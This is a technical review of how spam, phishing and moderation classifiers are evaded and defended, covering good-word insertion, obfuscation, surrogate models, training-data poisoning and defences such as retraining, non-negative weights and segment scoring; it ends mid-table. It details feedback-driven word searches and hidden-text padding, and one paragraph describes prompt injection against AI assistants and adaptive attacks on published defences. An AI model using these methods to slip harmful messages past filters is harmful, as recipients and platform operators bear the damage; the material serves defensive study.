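# Defending text classifiers against evasion: feature choice, content features, non-text signals, randomisation and ensembles

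## How text classifiers decide and how senders evade them

A content classifier is a program that sorts messages by whether they are unwanted or harmful. Examples include spam filters, phishing detectors, fake-review filters and the moderation models that screen posts on social platforms. This task differs from most other sorting because when a filter stops people sending harmful messages, they change the wording and try again. For example, spammers began to write "vi@gra" once filters had learned that "Viagra" occurs mostly in spam (Lowd and Meek, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*).

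Evasion means changing a harmful message so that a trained classifier lets it through while the message still serves its purpose. It does not alter the classifier. An attacker may instead corrupt the classifier's training data, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists under "poisoning". Poisoning is a separate problem and has different remedies.

### Score and threshold

Nearly all these programs turn a message into a number and compare the number with a cut-off. In the simplest design the program first reduces the message to features, measurable properties such as whether a particular word occurs. Each feature has a weight, positive if it pushes the score towards "harmful" and negative if it pushes towards "legitimate". The score is the sum

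$$\text{score} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. The classifier blocks the message when the score reaches the threshold.

A filter learns its weights from messages that people have labelled. A naive Bayes filter, for years the most popular kind, compares how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail. It treats the words as independent (hence "naive"), so their probabilities multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. A word's weight is roughly the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail. A word 7.4 times as common in spam gets about +2.0, and a word 3.3 times as common in legitimate mail gets about −1.2. Lowd and Meek point out that the maximum entropy filter, better known as logistic regression, is trained by a different criterion but also produces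 a list of weights and a threshold. Their filters had just under 290,000 features.

Lowering the threshold stops more spam but also raises the false positive rate, the share of legitimate messages that the classifier wrongly blocks. Losing an invoice usually does more damage than receiving an unwanted advertisement, so designers tend to set an acceptable false positive rate and then measure how much spam they miss. Vendors often choose the threshold for their customers. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (Salman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial services that return a spam score; one vendor recommends blocking above 6 on a scale of 0 to 10, the other above 3 on a scale of 0 to 6. Moderation systems return similar outputs. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, 2026) models them as a function that returns either a verdict or a toxicity score, and uses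 a default threshold of 0.5 for those that return a score.

Neural classifiers learn their own features from raw text during training, and these can depend on word order and context. Like weighted-sum classifiers, they then compute a score and compare it with a cut-off. They have no readable list of word weights, but an attacker can estimate a substitute. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) uses one such method on neural spam filters, replacing a word with a blank token and measuring how much the score changes. In a weighted sum, that change is exactly the word's weight. In a neural filter, it also depends on the neighbouring words, so the estimate holds only for that message. The weighted sum therefore helps explain why attacks on neural filters work, but it is less reliable for predicting which edit will succeed.

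### A toy filter

Suppose a filter gives "pills" a weight of +2.0, "cheap" +1.5, "click" +1.0, "meeting" −1.2 and "regards" −1.4, and ignores every other word. It blocks any message whose word weights add up to 2 or more.

| Message | Sum | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| cheap pills click | 1.5 + 2.0 + 1.0 | 4.5 | blocked |
| cheap pills click meeting regards | 4.5 − 1.2 − 1.4 | 1.9 | passes |
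| cheap p1lls click | 1.5 + 1.0 | 2.5 | blocked |
| ch3ap p1lls click | 1.0 | 1.0 | passes |

No single edit gets this message through, and only some pairs of edits do. Disguising "pills" and adding "regards" lowers the score to 1.1, which is enough, but disguising "click" instead of "pills" leaves it at 2.1, and the message is still blocked. The sender does best by targeting the words with the largest weights, positive or negative.

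Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, state this as an optimisation problem in which the attacker seeks the lowest possible score by changing at most $n_{\max}$ features. The solution is to take the features in descending order of absolute weight, disguising each positive word in the message and inserting each negative word missing from it, until $n_{\max}$ features have been changed. (In the toy filter the order is pills, cheap, regards, meeting, click.) They ran this attack on a public collection of real spam against filters with vocabularies of 1,000 to 20,000 words. After 30 to 50 changes per message, depending on the filter, all the spam passed, even with the threshold low enough to block 10% of legitimate mail. This is a worst case because the simulated attacker knew every weight and changed lists of features rather than actual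 emails, so nobody had to write a message that still worked as an advertisement.

### Four ways to change a message

Good-word insertion adds words typical of legitimate messages, as in the second row of the table. It leaves the sales pitch untouched and makes the message longer.

Word obfuscation alters a telling word so that it no longer matches the classifier's feature for it. For example, a sender can write "pills" as "p1lls" or replace one of its letters with a look-alike from another alphabet. The reader must still recognise the word, which limits how much the sender can change it.

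Substitution replaces a word the filter treats as suspicious with an ordinary one that has the same meaning. "Low-cost tablets click" scores 1.0 in the toy filter, the same as the disguised version, but it has no odd spelling to notice.

A sender can also rewrite the whole message. "Your repeat order is ready at a third of the usual price, see the link below" contains none of the five words and scores 0. Rewriting each message used to take a person some effort, but a language model can now generate versions until one passes.

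Hotoğlu and colleagues group their attacks by the size of the unit changed, from characters through words and sentences to whole AI-written paragraphs, and the four moves fit that scheme fairly well. However, some of their word-level attacks may not count as evasion. Deleting the words that mark a message as spam, or replacing them with antonyms, may well lower the score, but a message that now offers expensive pills instead of cheap ones is of little use to a spammer. Evasion also requires the message to keep its harmful meaning, so Yang and colleagues recruited readers to check that people could still recognise that meaning in the altered text. The attack success rate should count only attempts that meet both conditions, because an experiment that checks only the classifier's verdict will tend to overstate the danger.

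### What the attacker knows

Biggio and colleagues list five things an attacker might know: the training data, the features, the learning method, the trained weights with their threshold, and any feedback the classifier gives. Most experiments put the attacker in one of four positions.

An attacker who knows nothing about the filter has to guess which words will help. "Regards" helps against the toy filter and "hello" does not, but the sender cannot tell this without feedback.

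An attacker who sees the filter's verdicts on test messages can learn which words lower a message's score. If the filter blocks "cheap click" (score 2.5) and passes "cheap click regards" (score 1.1), then "regards" has a negative weight. The attacker can calculate that weight, −1.4, only if the service also returns the scores. Verdicts alone still help considerably. In Lowd and Meek's experiments, getting half of the blocked spam through took up to 150 added words without feedback and about 30 with it.

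The third position needs more preparation. The attacker trains a surrogate, a copy of the classifier built from similar messages or from the target's outputs. They develop an attack on the copy, where they can inspect every weight, and then send the result to the real filter. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to have similar boundaries between harmful and legitimate messages. NIST's example is a team of researchers who got past the security company Proofpoint's email protection by training such a copy and using what they learned from it. This was a demonstration, and NIST does not count it as an attack in the wild.

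The last case is full knowledge of the model, called the white-box setting. NIST describes this as a very strong assumption, used mainly to test a system against the worst case. It is realistic for some filters, however. Salman and colleagues' tests included spam models that anyone can download from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If an operator deploys one of these unchanged, spammers can download the same weights.

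### Inside and outside the wording

Everything in the toy filter is a text feature, computed from the wording of the message. Real systems add non-text signals, such as the sender's history, the account's behaviour or the message headers. Lowd and Meek's filters already used both words and features from the email headers. For text messages, Salman and colleagues describe network operators that inspect routing data and limit volume, and phone apps that check numbers against blacklists. To test the handling of text by itself, they sent their spam from a newly registered SIM card, which had no history for a reputation system to use.

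Salman and colleagues call what remained "content-based" filtering. In work on spam, "content" commonly means all the wording of a message, as opposed to its sender or route. It can also mean, more narrowly, what the author claims, offers or asks for. From here on, "content feature" refers to the narrower sense. A style feature reflects how the author wrote the message, including its tone, sentence forms and politeness. Content and style features are both text features.

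In the toy filter, "cheap" and "pills" reflect an offer and "click" reflects a request, so they are content features, while "regards" is just a courtesy. "Meeting" is harder to place. In legitimate mail it usually reflects the subject of the message, but a spammer can add it to the end without claiming that any meeting exists. Every evasion in the table exploits the fact that single words are crude stand-ins for content. The offer of cheap pills is the same in all four rows, and only the features meant to detect it change.

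### How much of the loss a defence recovers

Experiments on defences report their results in many different units. A common yardstick is the recovered share, the part of the loss caused by an attack that the defence removes:

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{L_{\text{attack}} - L_{\text{defended}}}{L_{\text{attack}} - L_{\text{clean}}}$$

$L$ is the share of harmful messages that the classifier misses at a fixed false positive rate. $L_{\text{clean}}$ is that share without an attack, $L_{\text{attack}}$ is the share under attack with no defence, and $L_{\text{defended}}$ is the share under attack with the defence. If a filter misses 10% of spam without an attack, 60% under attack and 20% under attack with the defence, the recovered share is (60 − 20) / (60 − 10), or 80%. The recovered share is negative if the defence makes the filter miss more spam under attack. The defence may also make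 the filter miss more spam when there is no attack, which the formula does not measure.

The fixed false positive rate matters because otherwise a filter can be made to look better at catching evasive messages just by lowering its threshold. In the toy example, lowering the threshold from 2 to 1.5 blocks the message padded with "meeting" and "regards", but it also blocks a colleague's note about cheap flights.

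Ahmed and Pourmoafi (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection*, show how a single accuracy figure can mislead. They trained a linear filter and a small neural one, both above 98% accuracy on ordinary mail, and tested them on 275 emails that earlier researchers had altered with automatic attack tools. Accuracy fell to about 64% for both, mostly because the filters wrongly blocked 70% and 76% of legitimate mail, up from under 2%. Missed phishing rose less, from about 1% to 13% for the linear filter and 9% for the neural one. An operator would have to raise the threshold to bring false positives back to a tolerable level, which would let through more phishing, but they did not measure how much more. Some of the fall in accuracy may not be due to tampering, since the 275 emails came from a different collection than the ordinary mail used for comparison.

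Their test was static, meaning that it used altered messages that were fixed in advance and not tuned against the defence. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) contains another static test, which applies a short series of predefined edits to a few spam text messages and records a neural classifier's spam probability after each one. Such a test measures how the classifier handles those edits. An adaptive attacker, who changes tactics in response to the defence in place, would use the result of each edit to choose the next.

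The toy filter shows how much the two measurements can differ. Suppose the defender notices "ch3ap p1lls click" and adds both odd spellings to the word list with the weights of the originals. On a file of old messages disguised in just this way, each message scores 4.5 again and the recovered share is 100%. The sender then switches to "che4p pi11s click", which brings the score back to 1.0 and the recovered share down to zero. An adaptive attacker can always reuse the old attack, so the static result is an upper bound on how well the defence does against an adaptive one. The static result alone doesn't show how far below that bound the adaptive result would fall.

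Evidence on how loose it tends to be comes mostly from defences of language models against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an AI assistant will process. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed injection templates with an attacker who revises the injection after seeing the outcome. Against defences that stopped most of the templates, the adaptive attacker succeeded up to 50% of the time. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They raised the rate above 90% for most of the 12.

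Those figures do not carry over directly to a spam filter, where the target and the attacker's aim are different. Nasr and colleagues also deliberately gave their attackers ample computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much effort that would take. A spammer has limited resources and may give up on a filter that a determined laboratory would get past quickly. But a defender who claims that a filter makes evasion harder has to measure the effort required, in test messages sent or words changed, and a static test does not measure that either.

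## Legitimate words added to spam, and three defences against them

Lowd and Meek measured how many words and test messages good-word insertion takes. They used Hotmail messages that volunteer recipients had labelled as spam or legitimate. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages from before May 2004, then tested both on 10,000 messages that other users received in the first eight days of that month. They set each threshold so that the filter wrongly blocked 10% of legitimate mail. They attributed part of this rate to volunteers mislabelling their mail, and found the filters easier to evade at 5%. At the 10% setting, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes.

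To compare the two sets of weights, they rescaled both so that the median blocked spam message scored exactly 1 above the threshold. Adding words whose weights sum to −1 therefore gets half of the blocked spam through. All their word counts are the number of added words needed to do this.

### Finding the right words

For an attacker without feedback, adding random dictionary words was counterproductive. So much spam already contained them that, on average, they counted slightly towards spam. Words common in ordinary English helped, but the attacker needed between about 850 and 2,100 of them. The best method was to rank words by how much more often they occur in public English text than in an archive of recent spam. With this ranking, 112 words were enough against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy, but both figures depend on a lucky choice of public text. The naive Bayes figure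 rises to 257 if the words come from Usenet discussions instead of Reuters news articles, and the maximum entropy figure rises to 735 if they come from Reuters instead of Usenet.

An attacker who sees verdicts but no scores can search for good words, starting from a legitimate message that the filter passes and a spam message that it blocks. The attacker removes words from the legitimate message one at a time, then adds words from the spam message one at a time, submitting each version until the filter blocks one. The last two versions differ by a single word and their scores fall on either side of the threshold, so one barely passes and the other is barely spam.

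In the First-N search, the attacker adds a dictionary word to the barely blocked message and submits it. If the message now passes, the word has a negative weight and goes on the list. The attacker tries more words until the list has N entries. The search can fail if the single word separating the two starting messages has a very large weight, because hardly any other word is strong enough to get the message through. In that case, the attacker can start again with another pair.

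First-N finds good words, but not necessarily the strongest. For the Best-N search, the attacker also collects spam-like words by adding dictionary words to the barely passing message and noting which ones get it blocked. The attacker then adds one spam-like word and one good word to the barely blocked message. If the message passes, the good word outweighs the spam-like one. Testing the good words against the same spam-like word divides them into a stronger and a weaker group, and repeating this with other spam-like words narrows the list to roughly the N strongest.

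Lowd and Meek ran each search 100 times against each filter, using a dictionary of 23,000 words. The table shows how many added words got half of the blocked spam through and, in brackets, how many test messages were needed to find those words.

| How the attacker chose the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First-N search | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
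| Best-N search | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The maximum entropy filter catches more ordinary spam than naive Bayes, but it is much easier to evade once the attacker has feedback. Its most negative weight was −0.63 on the rescaled measure, compared with −0.13 for naive Bayes, so one well-chosen word could move the median spam message nearly two-thirds of the way to being classified as legitimate.

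Whether the better lists justify the test messages needed to build them depends on the target. Lowd and Meek think 100,000 test messages are reasonable for getting 10 million emails past a filter, but even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

The obvious defence is to withhold feedback from the spammer. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, argues that this trivially defeats attacks that rely on feedback. An operator can, for example, suppress delivery-failure notices and block remote images that reveal when someone opens a message. The argument is less convincing for a public webmail service, where a spammer can open an account and check which messages reach the inbox. Withholding feedback also doesn't stop the attacks in the first row of the table, which don't need it.

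### Padding in current spam

A recipient who sees 112 irrelevant words under a sales pitch may become suspicious, a risk to the spammer that the word counts don't measure. But in email, the sender can hide the added words. *Too salty to handle*, from the security company Cisco Talos, covers emails its researchers saw between March 2024 and July 2025. One was a fake PayPal message that contained a cheerful sentence about an order, set in one-pixel type. The recipient can't see the sentence, but a filter that reads the email's underlying code still processes it. The natural countermeasure is to strip invisible text before classification. Hidden padding may be less common than invisible characters that break up suspicious words. *Exploring Content Concealment in Email* (2024) found 186 emails that used such characters and 23 with concealed words inserted into suspicious sentences.

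The attack can still work against newer classifiers. In *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, Tang and Li (2025) fine-tuned two early language models, BERT and GPT-2, as spam filters. They found useful words by attacking a simpler word-based classifier, then inserted them at various positions in spam, either as loose words or in sentences. They expected sentences to work better because language models take account of word order. They concluded that their filters were susceptible to these attacks, but it is hard to know why, because the filters read only the first 32 tokens (words or word fragments) of each message. Words added near the start could have pushed part of the spam past that limit. Cisco Talos gives an example with a somewhat newer model, GPT-4o mini. When a phishing email contained a little hidden text, the model described the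 email's purpose as scheduling a meeting instead of requesting an action. This is one hand-picked message, so it doesn't show how often the attack succeeds.

### Retraining on the padded spam

Training a filter on labelled spam that contains "regards" makes the word weaker evidence of legitimate mail. With enough such messages, the word stops helping the spammer. Something like this had already happened to random dictionary words by 2004, which is why they backfired in Lowd and Meek's first experiment.

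To test retraining, they split their 10,000 test messages in half. They padded the spam in the first half with random words from a list of 1,000 found by a First-N or Best-N search. They stopped adding words as soon as a message passed the filter, and if 100 words were not enough, they kept the original message. They then added multiple copies of this half to the training data, to give it more influence, and tested the retrained filters on the second half.

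Without retraining, First-N words reduced the amount of spam blocked by 62.5% for naive Bayes and 99.8% for maximum entropy. Best-N words reduced it by 87.2% and 99.9%. After retraining, every result was within about 1.4% of the original level, with or without padding, and nearly all the differences were improvements. Retraining therefore recovered close to 100% of the lost blocking. That figure may be slightly too high, because Lowd and Meek chose the number of copies by checking which worked best on the test data.

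The larger problem is that Lowd and Meek describe no new search against the retrained filter. The padded test messages drew on the same kind of word list that the filter had just seen in spam, so the test was static. It shows that a filter can neutralise a known list without getting worse at catching ordinary spam. It leaves open how long the next list would have to be and how many test messages a spammer would need to find it. They openly assume ("We assume (and hope!)") that operators can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

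There is some reason to doubt it. Their searches produced lists of up to 5,000 words, so a spammer who had used up 1,000 would have had others to try, though perhaps weaker ones. A First-N search also took only a few thousand test messages. But if the filter retrained every day, a spammer might have to repeat the search every day, and that expense, which nobody measured in these experiments, could matter to a spammer with thin margins.

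Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, found that retraining on padded spam had the same benefit and limitation. They added 10 good words to half of the training spam, and a logistic regression filter then caught 32% more spam in a test where half of the spam contained 500 good words. When they added 30 or more words to the training spam, padding began to make test messages easier to catch. But the padding in training and testing came from the same list of 1,000 words, and they point out that retraining works only when the same words recur.

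### Planted training mail

Retraining also gives senders some influence over what the filter learns. An attacker can send spam full of ordinary words without intending it to be delivered. Once the operator trains the filter on these messages as spam, those words count against legitimate mail that contains them.

In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tried this on SpamBayes, a widely used filter that sorts mail into spam, legitimate and unsure. They assumed the attacker could write the body of a message but not its headers, and that the operator would correctly label every attack message as spam. Some attack messages contained an entire English dictionary of 98,568 words. A more effective version used the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, which include slang and common misspellings. When such messages made up about 1% of a training set of 10,000, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate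 mail. Most users would then be better off switching the filter off, which would also let spam through.

The 1% figure understates the size of the attack, because each message is very long. When it made up 2% of messages, the Usenet version contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail. A limit on message length would presumably catch the crude form, although an attacker could respond by sending more, shorter messages.

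Nelson and colleagues had more success with a screening step. Before accepting a new message for training, the operator trains small filters with and without it and compares their errors on a validation set. The operator rejects the message if it increases the errors too much. In a preliminary test, this caught every dictionary message and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages.

Screening failed against a narrower attack, however. A contractor who wants to stop a client from receiving a rival's bid could send the client spam containing words likely to appear in the bid, such as the rival's name and products. In the experiment, 300 such messages changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targeted emails, even though the attacker had guessed only 30% of each target's words. Screening cannot easily detect this attack because it affects an email that has not yet arrived and is unlike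 anything in the validation set.

Retraining at least gives the operator a clean starting point. *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2018) distinguishes retraining from first training, where planted messages are already scattered through the data and the operator doesn't know which they are. In retraining, the operator knows which batch is new and can compare it with a model built from older mail. The paper claims that its defence works in both cases for naive Bayes filters.

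Graham-Cumming, writing two years before Nelson and colleagues, judged poisoning to be real but "either impractical or defeatable". His own experiment supports "impractical". He diluted a filter's spam vocabulary with 341,700 one-word messages, but only 101 of 3,417 spam messages were delivered as a result. He also describes a 2004 study by Stern, Mason and Shepherd that is harder to dismiss. They added common English words to spam used for both training and testing. Precision (the share of blocked messages that really are spam) fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. Ordinary padded spam can have this effect even if nobody plans an attack on the training data. An operator who retrains on such spam should therefore check the effect on legitimate mail each time, as well as the amount of spam caught.

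### Forbidding negative weights

Good-word insertion works only if some words lower the score. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, prevented this by requiring every weight to be zero or higher. Adding a word can then only raise the score or leave it unchanged, so a blocked message stays blocked whatever words the sender adds. This holds even against an adaptive attacker, as long as the attacker can only insert words.

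In a small change to training, the program resets any negative weight to zero after each update. Words typical of legitimate mail still help determine during training how much evidence of spam the filter should require, but they don't affect the score of a new message.

Fleshman and colleagues tested the idea on two public email collections, TREC 2006 and TREC 2007, using the 10,000 most common words in each as features. Their attacker knew all the weights and appended the words with the most negative weights to each spam message. Adding 7 words per message in the 2006 collection and 4 in the 2007 collection got all the spam past ordinary filters, but adding words had no effect on the constrained filters.

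Constraining the filters lowered their accuracy on mail that nobody had tampered with, from 96.5% to 82.6% on the 2006 collection and from 99.7% to 93.6% on the 2007 one. The share of spam missed rose from 0.7% to 18% in 2006 and from 0.1% to 6% in 2007. If the test sets had the same proportion of spam as the full collections, the reported precision implies that the constrained filters also blocked about 15% of legitimate mail in 2006 and 7% in 2007, rates that few operators would accept.

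In the toy filter, setting the weights of "meeting" and "regards" to zero raises the padded pills advertisement's score back to 4.5, so the filter blocks it. But the same change raises the score of a colleague's note reading "cheap flights, click before the meeting, regards" from −0.1 to 2.5, so the filter wrongly blocks that too. Retraining would adjust the other weights and the threshold, but it could not restore the evidence those two words gave that the note was harmless.

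Obfuscation still works. "Ch3ap p1lls click" scores 1.0 with or without the negative weights, because the sender has removed evidence of spam and added nothing. Substitution works for the same reason. Fleshman and colleagues accept this, but argue that it is worth forcing spammers to remove or change words because this takes more effort than appending a ready-made list. It does take more effort, but it may not be much more when disguising two words is enough. Hotoğlu and colleagues summarise an experiment by Ozkan and others on naive Bayes and support vector machine filters, in which adding words and substituting words both reduced accuracy substantially, while obfuscation had a limited effect. Of these three attacks, a ban on negative weights stops only adding words.

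The guarantee also depends on insertion doing nothing except adding features. Fleshman and colleagues found an exception when they applied the same constraint to MalConv, a neural network that detects malicious Windows programs. Appending harmless-looking bytes got 95.4% of files past the original network and 0.6% past the constrained one. Those few files got through because the network pads short files to a fixed length with a filler symbol, which it had learned in training to count as weak evidence of malware. The appended bytes replaced some of the filler and so removed some of that evidence.

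Something similar could happen to a mail filter that reads only the beginning of each message, since words added at the top would push the sales pitch beyond the cut-off. It could also happen if the features are word proportions, because padding makes every suspicious word a smaller fraction of the text. The features in the spam experiment recorded only whether a word appeared anywhere in the message, which avoids both problems.

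For neural networks, Fleshman and colleagues imposed the constraint on every layer. Pretrained language models have negative weights throughout, so an operator cannot get this guarantee simply by fine-tuning one. Fleshman and colleagues also suggest using an unconstrained filter normally and switching to the constrained one during an attack, which would limit the constraint's drawbacks to those periods. The operator would then have to recognise when an attack is under way. They proposed using the constrained model's confidence as the signal, having found that it was much lower under attack, but they did not test the arrangement.

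### Scoring the parts of a message separately

Jorgensen and colleagues kept the negative weights but limited how far they reach. Their filter divides each message into segments and blocks it if any one segment looks like spam. In machine learning this is called the multiple-instance rule: a collection is positive if at least one of its members is positive, and negative only if all of them are negative. If $p_j$ is the estimated probability that segment $j$ is spam, the probability for the whole message is

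$$P(\text{spam}) = 1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_k)$$

If the first half of a message is a sales pitch with a spam probability of 0.9 and the second half is harmless padding with a probability of 0.05, the formula gives 1 − 0.1 × 0.95, or about 0.91. More padding in the second half can lower the result only to 0.9. Training requires labels only for whole messages, and the filter adjusts the word weights until the combined probabilities fit those labels as well as possible.

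Nearly everything depends on how the filter divides the message. The simplest of the four methods they tried cuts it in half, on the theory that spammers put their padding at the beginning or the end so that people can still read the pitch. Another method ignores position and sorts the words into three groups, according to whether they were more typical of spam, more typical of legitimate mail, or neither in the training data. Each group becomes a segment. Added good words then end up in the legitimate group, where they cannot offset the spam-like words. (The other two methods work on the message's word statistics and did no better than cutting it in half.)

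The experiments used 36,674 messages from the TREC 2006 collection, arranged by date in 11 batches. Each filter was trained on one batch and tested on the next. Half of the spam in the test batch was padded with up to 500 words drawn at random from a list of 1,000 good words. Jorgensen and colleagues held precision at 0.9 and measured recall, the share of spam blocked. Because only half of the spam was padded, a filter that missed nearly all the padded messages would have a recall of about 0.5.

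| Filter | Recall, no added words | Recall, 500 added words |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, whole message | 0.984 | 0.500 |
| Logistic regression, whole message | 0.986 | 0.567 |
| Segments: two halves | 0.972 | 0.673 |
| Segments: word groups | 0.963 | 0.927 |

Compared with ordinary logistic regression, the recovered share is about 86% for word groups and 25% for halves. These figures are approximate because the experiment fixed precision, not the false positive rate. The filter's main advantage over retraining is that it needed no padded messages in its training data. Combining the two defences did not help here. Training the word-group filter on spam with 10 added words per padded message lowered its recall on the heavily padded test by 5.5%, perhaps because the training spam made the groups harder to separate. It was still the best of the filters.

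Cutting messages in half fails once the spammer spreads the padding out. Zhou, Jorgensen and Inge, in *Countering Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, show a layout with "low", "mortgage" and "rate" in a column down the middle of the page and good words on either side. The recipient can still read the offer, but both halves contain mostly good words. If each half has a spam probability of 0.2, the formula gives only 0.36.

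Jorgensen and colleagues tested a version of this by inserting three good words before and after every six words of the original message, up to the same total of 500. Recall fell to 0.506, compared with 0.673 when the words came at the end. That is lower than the 0.567 of ordinary logistic regression, which ignores word order and so is unaffected by the rearrangement. The recovered share is about −15%, so this filter was worse than no defence against a spammer who knew how it worked. Without rearranging anything, a spammer can also append a block of good words so long that it spills into the half containing the pitch. Jorgensen and colleagues think this happened in the first experiment, where recall fell substantially only after more than 50 added words.

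Mixing the words has no effect on the word-group method, since the filter sorts them by type wherever they appear. To find the method's limits, Jorgensen and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the training data and the 500 words that the filters used as features. They added every useful good word to every spam message. The word-group filter kept a precision of 0.772 and a recall of 0.743, while ordinary logistic regression fell to 0.113 and 0.057. The researchers still considered all the filters "defeated for practical purposes". Even with the word-group filter, nearly a quarter of the messages in the spam folder would be legitimate.

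The formula suggests that padding weakened this filter because the legitimate and neutral groups also contribute to the combined probability, and added words can reduce their contribution to nothing, leaving only the spam-like group. When Jorgensen and colleagues discarded the other two groups, padding had no effect, but recall never rose above 0.757, even on unaltered mail. Logistic regression trained only on spam-like words reached a recall of 0.723. The constrained filter of Fleshman and colleagues had a similar limitation, with a recall of 0.820 on the same collection. All three filters are immune to padding because they ignore evidence that a message is legitimate, but they miss a good deal of ordinary spam as a result.

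Fleshman and colleagues present their precision of 0.912 and recall of 0.820 as an improvement on the word-group filter under full-knowledge attack. The comparison is not quite fair, because they used 10,000 words as features, while Jorgensen and colleagues used 500 and trained each filter on only about 3,300 messages before testing it on later mail. It isn't clear which method is better without a test of both under the same conditions.

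The word-group filter needs to find spam-like words in the message, so a sender can hide one from it by writing "p1lls" for "pills". Jorgensen and colleagues deliberately left disguised words out of their experiments and suggested that a separate program could restore the original spellings before classification.

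## Spreading weight over many features and choosing features that are hard to replace

Disguising words works best when a few words supply most of the score. In the toy filter, "cheap pills click" scores 4.5 against a threshold of 2, and disguising "pills" and "cheap" brings it to 1.0. If the same 4.5 points came from nine words worth 0.5 each, the sender would have to disguise six of them, because disguising five would leave the score at exactly 2, which the filter still blocks. Six odd spellings would also make the advertisement harder to read.

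Legitimate words need the same treatment. If "regards" and "meeting" kept their weights of −1.4 and −1.2, adding both would lower the nine-word message's score to 1.9 and get it through without disguising any words.

A natural measure of robustness is the smallest number of feature changes that gets a blocked message through, averaged over many spam messages. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, call this the hardness of evasion. For a message $x$, the attacker looks for the altered version $x'$ that solves

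$$\min_{x'}\; c(x',x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{score}(x') < \text{threshold}$$

where $c$ counts the features that differ. If some changes cost more than others, $c$ can add up prices instead. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, used the sum of $a_i|x'_i - x_i|$, where $a_i$ is the cost of changing feature $i$ by one unit.

A weighted sum puts a lower limit on the number of changes a sender needs. If a message scores $m$ above the threshold and no weight exceeds $M$ in absolute value, $k$ changes lower the score by at most $kM$, so the sender needs more than $m/M$ changes. For the toy message, $m = 2.5$, so the sender needs at least two changes if $M = 2.0$ and at least six if $M = 0.5$. Halving every weight and the threshold would not raise this limit, because $m$ would halve too. To raise it, the filter has to draw the same evidence from more words, and the message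 has to contain those words. A sender can always get a three-word advertisement past the toy filter by disguising all three words, whatever the weights.

Lowd and Meek's good-word experiments give rough support for spreading weight over many features. Their naive Bayes filter had much smaller negative weights than their maximum entropy filter and took about three times as many well-chosen words to evade, though the two filters also differed in other ways.

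### Training with the best words removed

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, train a filter as though an opponent had deleted the most useful words from every message. The opponent may delete up to $K$ features per message and chooses the ones that contribute most to the correct answer. Training then looks for weights that still classify the remainder correctly:

$$\min_w\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - y_i\,w\cdot x_i + s_i\bigr)$$

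Here $y_i$ is 1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail, $w\cdot x_i$ is the score measured from the threshold, and $s_i$ is the sum of the $K$ largest contributions $y_i w_j x_{ij}$ in message $i$. The constant $C$ sets how much errors count relative to the penalty on large weights. Without $s_i$, this is the ordinary training rule for a linear support vector machine (SVM), which also learns a list of weights and a threshold.

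With $K = 2$, training would score "cheap pills click" on "click" alone, which gives 1.0 in the toy filter. This would count as an error, so training would raise the weights of other words found in such messages until losing any two words made little difference.

Globerson and Roweis demonstrated the effect on artificial data with 20 features, one of which was far more informative than the rest. As they deleted that feature from the test data with increasing probability, the error rate of an ordinary SVM rose, while that of the robust version with $K = 1$ stayed roughly constant. They chose worst-case deletion over random deletion because nobody knows in advance which features will disappear. Worst-case deletion also suits spam filters because spammers choose which words to disguise.

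The method has limits as a spam defence. It models an attack as setting features to zero, which matches disguising a word but not adding one. The opponent it assumes also deletes words from legitimate mail, which a spammer cannot do, so some of the protection is unnecessary and may reduce accuracy. The method also needs a lot of computation, because the number of variables grows with the number of messages multiplied by the number of features. Globerson and Roweis considered it feasible for about a thousand of each, far fewer than Lowd and Meek's filters used.

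*Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness* (Kolcz and Teo, 2009) is an early source for the simpler idea of making the weights more even. One method is to scale down the strongest features and train again. If "pills" counts as 0.5 instead of 1 when present, it needs twice the weight to have the same effect, so a penalty on large weights shifts some of the weight to other words, such as "cheap" and "click". Another method is to train many linear filters on random subsets of the words and average their weights. Filters trained without "pills" have to rely on other words, and the average is still a single list of weights.

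### Which penalty suits which attacker

Most training methods already include a regulariser, a penalty on the weights that discourages the filter from fitting chance patterns in its training data. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) shows that the choice of penalty also determines which kind of attack the filter withstands best.

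| Penalty | Formula | Attacker it suits | Effect on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | $\sum_j \lvert w_j\rvert$ | changes every feature by a small amount | many are exactly zero |
| 2-norm | $\sum_j w_j^2$ | spreads moderate changes over many features | large ones shrink, few are exactly zero |
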